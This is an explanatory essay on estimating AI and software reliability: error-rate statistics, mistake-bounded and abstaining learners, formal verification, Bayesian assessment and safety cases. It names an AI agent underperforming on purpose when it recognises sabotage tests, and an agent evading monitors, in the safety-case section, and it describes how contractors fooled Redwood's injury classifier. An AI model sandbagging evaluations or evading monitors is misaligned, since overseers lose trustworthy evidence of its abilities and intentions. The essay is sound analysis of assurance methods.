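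Yudkowsky's central claim is that people can safely experiment only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, and must rely on what they learned from those systems once stronger ones can: "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence." Critics have often taken this to mean that earlier failures teach nothing. A reply to his essay quotes Christiano's objection that "we will be able to learn a lot about alignment from experiments". Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the question is whether people will learn enough. That depends on how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones, which neither side has measured.

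Whether a low average error rate is enough also depends on whether mistakes will at some point become irreversible. Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) ties a "first critical try" to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Before that point, developers can learn from failures as usual. If progress is smooth, as Garriga-Alonso argues, one new model is less likely to cross that line suddenly. Smooth progress is less reassuring if many systems become more powerful together and share a flaw.

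Several people who favour gradual correction agree that it has a limit. Anthropic's essay says that its assumptions are likely to start failing once systems reason much better than people. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, as saying that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models, but that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that rewarding good behaviour in training can be "very effective in the average case" but brittle in situations the training didn't cover. *An Alien Mind* concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

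The evidence so far favours gradual correction for today's limited, closely watched deployments, where companies have stopped models and repaired them. It is much less informative about a system that can defeat the monitoring, because every recorded success depended on somebody noticing the failure and still being able to intervene.

### Comparing a system with people

People make irreversible mistakes too, and we don't ban them from driving or practising medicine. Every year, human drivers speed through residential areas and hit pedestrians, which *Learning with catastrophes* gives as an example of something that should never happen. The harm can't be undone, but investigators can study each crash and make the next one less likely, so it makes sense to set a limit on the rate of such crashes. If a machine does the same job with fewer deaths, more people would die if we refused to use it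 until it was perfect.

The theory of asking for help also uses a human standard. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe with the mentor's. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, an agent that meets the standard may have about the same chance.

Comparing a machine's error rate with people's is fair when the machine replaces them at the same task, under the same conditions, and its mistakes cause the same kinds of harm. Waymo's record comes close to meeting this standard for injuries on the streets where its taxis drive. The human error rate should also reflect the usual precautions. A hospital's error rate depends on pharmacists who catch doctors' mistakes, so comparing software with a doctor working alone would be misleading.

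Total harm can rise even when a machine has a lower error rate than the people who did the task before. If it makes half as many mistakes per use but the task is done four times as often, there will be twice as many mistakes. The extra use may well be worth it, but comparing the machine's error rate with the human one doesn't settle that.

Correlated mistakes weaken the comparison further. Suppose two doctors each miss 5% of tumours. If their mistakes are independent, a second opinion reduces the share missed to 0.25%. If both simply accept the answer of the same model, which also misses 5%, the second opinion adds nothing. (Doctors' mistakes aren't fully independent either, because some tumours are hard for everyone to see.)

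A shared fault can also cause a disaster larger than any one person could. Suppose prescription errors kill 100 people a year in some country, and software would cut this to 20, but a faulty update could kill 10,000 people before anyone stopped it. The software saves 80 lives in an ordinary year, so it is worse on average if the yearly chance of such an update is above 80/10,000, or 0.8%. By the rule of three, it would take about 375 years without such a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the chance is lower. The drop in ordinary deaths would be clear within a year or two, but it would not help estimate the chance of a faulty update.

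For some harms, such as human extinction, there is no human error rate to compare with. People who worry about these harms use absolute targets instead, and their risk estimates are judgements, not measured rates. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Transformer also quotes Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the work on asking for help, as saying that companies "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer" to match the risks that people accept from nuclear reactors. Making a 5% risk a million times smaller would reduce it to one in 20 million.

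## What can support a safety claim that testing cannot reach?

Showing that a risk is below one in 20 million takes about 60 million trials without a failure, by the rule of three, and nobody can run even one trial of human extinction. Claims that such risks are low therefore need other evidence. Theorists prove limits on how many mistakes a learner can ever make, testers deliberately search for failures, and engineers prove properties of programs or combine several kinds of evidence in one argument.

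All of this evidence depends on assumptions, and doubt about an assumption limits the claim it can support. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest a cautious way to allow for this, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. If $A$ is the assumption, then

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \leq \Pr[\text{failure} \mid A] + \Pr[A \text{ is false}].$$

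Suppose a proof shows that a controller can't fail as long as its sensors work as their manual describes. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the manual is wrong, the proof supports a failure probability of one in 1,000, not zero.

### A limit on lifetime mistakes

A system with a constant error rate keeps making mistakes for as long as people use it. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied a stricter measure, the total number of mistakes a learner ever makes. The learner sees one case at a time, makes a prediction and then finds out the right answer. The cases don't have to come from a fixed distribution, and an opponent may even choose them.

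Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) use an example in *Knows What It Knows* to show how such a limit can arise. A bar has ten regulars. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. Each night the owner sees who has come and wants to predict whether there will be a fight, but doesn't know which regulars are the instigator and the peacemaker. There are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs.

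The halving algorithm, which Littlestone adapted from earlier work, keeps a list of the pairs that fit everything seen so far and predicts what most of them imply. Suppose five regulars come on the first night. There will be a fight if the instigator is among those five and the peacemaker is among the other five, which is true of 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The other 65 pairs imply a quiet night, so the algorithm predicts one. If a fight breaks out, the algorithm crosses off those 65 pairs.

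Every mistake removes at least half of the list, because at least half of the pairs implied the wrong prediction. The correct pair always stays on it. If the list starts with $N$ candidates and the algorithm makes $M$ mistakes, then

$$1 \leq \frac{N}{2^M} \quad\Rightarrow\quad M \leq \log_2 N.$$

For 90 pairs, $\log_2 N$ is about 6.5, so the algorithm makes at most six mistakes however many years the bar stays open. With a million candidate rules, it makes at most 19.

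The owner can't use the limit to predict when the mistakes will come. Littlestone points out that an opponent could repeat one case for as long as they liked before presenting others that the learner can't yet handle. The limit also counts every mistake equally, and six would be too many if one of them could be fatal.

### Learners that ask instead of guessing

Li and colleagues let the learner answer "I don't know", after which it sees the right answer. It must make no mistakes, apart from a small agreed chance of failure, and can abstain only a limited number of times. In the bar example, the learner keeps the same list of pairs but predicts only when every pair implies the same outcome. When the pairs disagree, it abstains, and the right answer eliminates at least one of them. It therefore abstains at most 89 times and is never wrong.

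Avoiding every mistake can require a learner to ask for the answer very often. Suppose the answer is yes only when certain features are all present, and the learner has to find out which of 40 features matter. A learner that may guess can do this with at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to abstain and ask about a million times.

A human expert may also act differently on two occasions in the same situation, so there may be no single right answer to learn. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that copies such an expert in a world that never resets. It keeps many models of the expert and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the more plausible models assigns to it. If one such model gives the expert a 90% chance of braking and a 10% chance of steering, and another gives 60% and 40%, the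 learner brakes with probability 60%, steers with probability 10% and asks the expert the remaining 30% of the time. As the models' predictions converge, it asks less often.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this learner comes to act like the expert. They also proved that events that are extremely unlikely when the expert acts remain unlikely when the learner acts. In a simulation of a travel agent recommending restaurants to fussy clients, the learner started with about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left.

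The proved limits are far weaker than this result. The theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the learner's probabilities of asking. If the learner starts with equal belief in every model, the limit for this simulation is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, but even a learner certain to ask at every step would only reach 32,768. The limit on disasters is loose too. For rare enough events, squaring the expert's probability (say, from one in a million to one in a trillion) lowers the learner's limit only about eightfold.

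All of these guarantees assume that a correct rule or model is among the candidates. Suppose the bar has two instigators, and only one has come so far. The learner may narrow its list to a single pair and stop asking. When the other instigator comes alone, the learner will confidently predict a quiet night and be wrong. Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption can't be met in many contexts, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. Someone who is only 95% sure that the list contains a correct rule can't use the theorem alone to claim a failure probability below 5%.

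### Paying people to break a filter

A developer can also look for failures directly, without assuming anything about a list of rules. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, to build a system that would never make one particular kind of mistake. A language model continued a story by one sentence, and a classifier was meant to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The injuries stood in for catastrophes in a high-stakes setting.

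The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, mostly based on fan fiction, then did three rounds of adversarial training, in which people or programs look for inputs that a model gets wrong and the developers add them to its training data. Contractors first wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3 then paraphrased these passages to produce more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

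| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fool the classifier with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to fool it without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The classifier missed very few injuries even before adversarial training, largely because the researchers set a very strict cut-off. It blocked any passage that it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This did little harm because the language model could write another sentence, and raters judged the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. Such a strict cut-off would not suit a bank, which would soon lose customers if it blocked a quarter of their legitimate payments.

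The experiment can't show whether adversarial training made failures rarer in ordinary use. People had to label 100,033 passages to find 2,447 injuries. Two misses among those injuries give a 95% interval for the miss rate of about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the rate could have halved or doubled without anyone noticing.

That September, the team wrote in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that their first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, one researcher used the tool to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The researcher found this failure in about 40 minutes.

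The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had killed a person the day before, because they were told to get the classifier's score as low as possible and vague injuries did this best. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' passages, which wouldn't help it with other injuries. The team recommended training on the worst failures and retraining much more often during the search. The classifier was a small model even for 2022, so its failures aren't evidence of how often a current model would fail.

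### Why an unsuccessful search doesn't give a failure rate

How quickly people find a failure depends on how they search, and may have little to do with how often the failure occurs in use. Suppose model A fails on one in 1,000 ordinary requests, all of a kind that no tester thinks to try. Model B fails only on a strange string of symbols, which a search program finds in a minute. The search makes A look safer, although ordinary users would almost never see B fail.

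A search gives some evidence of how much effort an attacker would need. If testers search for 300 hours without finding a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that people searching in the same way would find fewer than one per 100 hours on average. Even so, 1,000 similar attackers who each searched for an hour could find ten failures. A more skilled attacker might find them much faster, and if anyone published a method, others could use it without having to search.

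A search that finds a failure is easier to interpret than one that finds none, because one example proves that the failure is possible. A severe enough failure can justify stopping a release, even when nobody knows how common it is.

### Covering every input

Testers can run some small programs on every possible input. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, considers software that takes three whole numbers from 0 to 255 and three yes-or-no flags, which gives $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, possible inputs. At the speed Ashmore measured for a similar program, a computer with 32 processor cores could check them all in under four hours. For a larger program, testers may be able to check every input that requires one critical action, such as shutting down a machine.

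Nobody can test every possible input to a neural network that takes images as input. Even the 32-by-32-pixel format of CIFAR-10 allows about $10^{7398}$ different images. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof to cover a whole range of inputs at once.

As an invented example, take a very small network that decides whether a car should brake. Its inputs are the distance to an obstacle, $d$, and the car's speed, $v$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes

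$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2v-d), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, d+v-1), \qquad b = h_1 - h_2,$$

and the car brakes if $b$ is above 0.5. The specification is that it must brake whenever $d$ is at most 0.2 and $v$ is at least 0.5. For those inputs, $2v-d$ is between 0.8 and 2, so $h_1$ is at least 0.8. The highest possible value of $d+v-1$ is 0.2, so $h_2$ is at most 0.2. Therefore

$$b \geq 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6,$$

and the car brakes for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the range. A billion tests without a failure couldn't establish that.

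This method can fail to prove something true. It combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, although no single input produces both. The real minimum of $b$ is 0.8, so the car would still meet the specification if it braked only when $b$ was above 0.7, but this calculation wouldn't prove it. In a network with many layers, the gap between the calculated and real bounds can grow until the calculated bounds are useless, while more exact methods can take too long to run. The National Academies list making verification work on larger systems as a research need.

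### Deciding what to prove

Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons for caution about proofs. First, people and programs sometimes make errors in proofs, though better tools can reduce these errors. More basically, a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings. The braking proof is about the numbers $d$ and $v$. If the camera fails to detect a cyclist, the theorem is still true, but $d$ will be wrong and the car may not brake.

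In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that a proof could not give practically complete assurance for any real application. Proofs have become much more useful since then. In 2009, for example, researchers completed a proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification.

Engineers can write down what the core of an operating system should do, but specifying safe behaviour for a chatbot is much harder. Proving that a chatbot never helps anyone commit a violent crime would require a formula that correctly classifies every possible reply to every possible request. Redwood chose physical injury partly because non-experts could recognise it fairly easily, but its labellers still disagreed about some passages and needed a third person to decide. According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples.

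A developer could use a classifier in place of a written definition, but the proof would show only that the replies pass the classifier. A proof that every story passed Redwood's filter wouldn't have ruled out the one about the man with the exploding eyes.

Engineers can often prove things about the ordinary software around a model more easily than about the model itself. Suppose an AI agent can send money only through a payment program that requires a person's approval for any transfer above $100. A proof that the program enforces this rule would show that no single unapproved transfer can exceed $100, whatever the model does. The agent could still make 10,000 transfers of $99, so the engineers would also need to limit the total.

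### Eight good projects and 1,000 clean tests

An assessor often has several kinds of evidence about the same system, none of which is enough alone. One kind is the developer's record. If all $n$ of a company's previous systems met their reliability targets, and the assessor began with no opinion about the company, the chance that the next system will meet its target is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

Eight successes in eight projects give a 90% probability that the next will succeed. The calculation assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

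Now suppose the new system also passes 1,000 independent trials. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with an initial belief, called a prior, which normally requires the assessor to give a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues set out in 2011, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and is least favourable to the system.

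Suppose the company's record makes the assessor 90% sure that the system has no serious fault and will never fail. The assessor has no opinion about how often it would fail otherwise. Let $p$ be its failure rate per use if it does have a fault. After $n$ clean trials, the chance that the next $m$ uses will all go well is

$$\frac{0.9+0.1(1-p)^{n+m}}{0.9+0.1(1-p)^{n}}.$$

To be cautious, the assessor chooses the $p$ that makes this chance as low as possible. For 1,000 clean trials and a million future uses, that $p$ is about seven failures per million uses, and the chance of no failures in those future uses is 90.1%. With no trials, it would have been 90%. The trials add very little because a fault this rare would hardly ever appear in 1,000 trials but would almost certainly appear in a million uses. The system would have to pass about 3.4 million trials to raise the chance to 99%.

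The trials are more useful for predicting a single use. The chance that the next use fails is at most about 1 in 25,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for an assessor who initially considered every failure rate equally plausible.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with an ordinary Bayesian calculation. They considered a program that had run for 1,000 hours without failing, and asked what an assessor would need to have believed before the test to now give it a 50% chance of lasting another million hours. In one example, the assessor had already given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test added only 4 percentage points. They concluded that combining testing with other evidence can support slightly stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims close to the numerical targets for aircraft.

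### Building around a part that fails

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the whole system so that its software doesn't need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate backups were necessary. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend putting the safety functions in simple, separate subsystems, which are easier to check.

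The National Academies take the same approach to machine learning in cars, medical robots and power grids. They compare a leading ImageNet model's 97% accuracy with a common safety target of one error in a billion, and conclude that existing machine learning methods can't close the gap alone. The comparison is rough, because the 97% allows the model five guesses per image and targets of one in a billion are usually per hour, but the gap is very large in any units. Suppose a camera system misses 3% of obstacles, and three further safeguards each catch 99% of what gets past the one before. If they fail independently, the system still misses three obstacles in 100 million, which is 30 times the target. In reality the failures will be related, because heavy rain, for example, can affect several sensors at once.

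The National Academies therefore want components that can report when they are likely to be wrong, so that the rest of the system can respond. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, gives the example of a car that slows down and takes more pictures when it is uncertain. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, told Frueh that systems also need ways to detect a likely mistake and switch to a more reliable backup. Other research goals include:

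- components that recognise inputs outside their competence, such as an X-ray showing a disease missing from the training data
- ways to specify how much training data a component needs and what variation the data must cover
- tests for particular conditions and tasks, because general performance scores usually aren't enough to judge safety
- a process for collecting unfamiliar cases, retraining the component on them and checking it again.

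A component that recognised every unfamiliar input would be like the learner that abstains instead of guessing, and would depend on a similar assumption. The National Academies acknowledge that a system can detect new kinds of input only if its training data already vary in all the important ways, which nobody can check before deployment.

The New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, argues that machine learning's benefits will remain sharply limited because it is difficult to use in safety-critical applications. Waymo's injury record shows that this difficulty can sometimes be overcome. Its cars combine learned components with several kinds of sensor, and they drive only in areas the company has chosen. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, told Frueh that safety engineers restrict where a system operates, whereas machine learning researchers want models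 that work everywhere. A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to restrict, and the committee didn't focus on chatbots.

### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case combines all the evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests, proofs, records or features of the design. A safety case for an AI agent might claim that the agent has no harmful goals, that it lacks the skill to do serious damage, that a monitor would detect an attempt, and that people could stop it in time.

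How these claims fit together matters as much as the evidence for each. Suppose the developer is 95% sure of each of the four. If safety depends on all four being true, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 20%. If any one would be enough, and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are false is only 1 in 160,000. But they probably aren't independent, since a model skilled enough to do serious damage may also be skilled enough to avoid a monitor.

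AI companies have begun to publish arguments of this kind. In a pilot report on sabotage in October 2025, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions, though it didn't express this risk as a failure rate. The company was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being noticed.

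Test results can support individual claims in such an argument. If an agent fails 100 out of 100 independent sabotage tasks, the rule of three puts its success rate on similar tasks below about 3%. This is evidence that the agent lacks the skill, but it doesn't estimate how often the agent will attempt sabotage in use. The evidence is weaker if the agent might recognise the tasks as tests and fail on purpose.

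Critics object that a careful structure can make weak evidence look strong. Ashmore gives an example in which an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if some other part fails. The backup fails once in 100 times and the other part once in 100,000. Engineers who can't measure the program's failure rate sometimes enter an implausibly low one, such as $10^{-31}$. The other part then appears to cause almost all the risk, so they try to improve it. But the evidence may support only a rate of one failure in 100 for the program. At that rate, if the failures are independent, the program and its backup would fail together once in 10,000 times, which is ten times as often as the other part fails.

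A strong prior belief can do the same damage without any numbers. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

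Defenders of these methods can reply that engineers rely on prior beliefs whether or not they write them down, and that other people can challenge a belief only if they can see it. Once a belief is written down, other people can also check how much the estimate depends on it. If the assessor in the earlier example were 50% rather than 90% sure that the system had no serious fault, the cautious estimate of its chance of getting through a million uses would fall from about 90% to about 50%. Two assessors who disagreed about the company's record would still disagree almost as much after seeing the same 1,000 clean trials.
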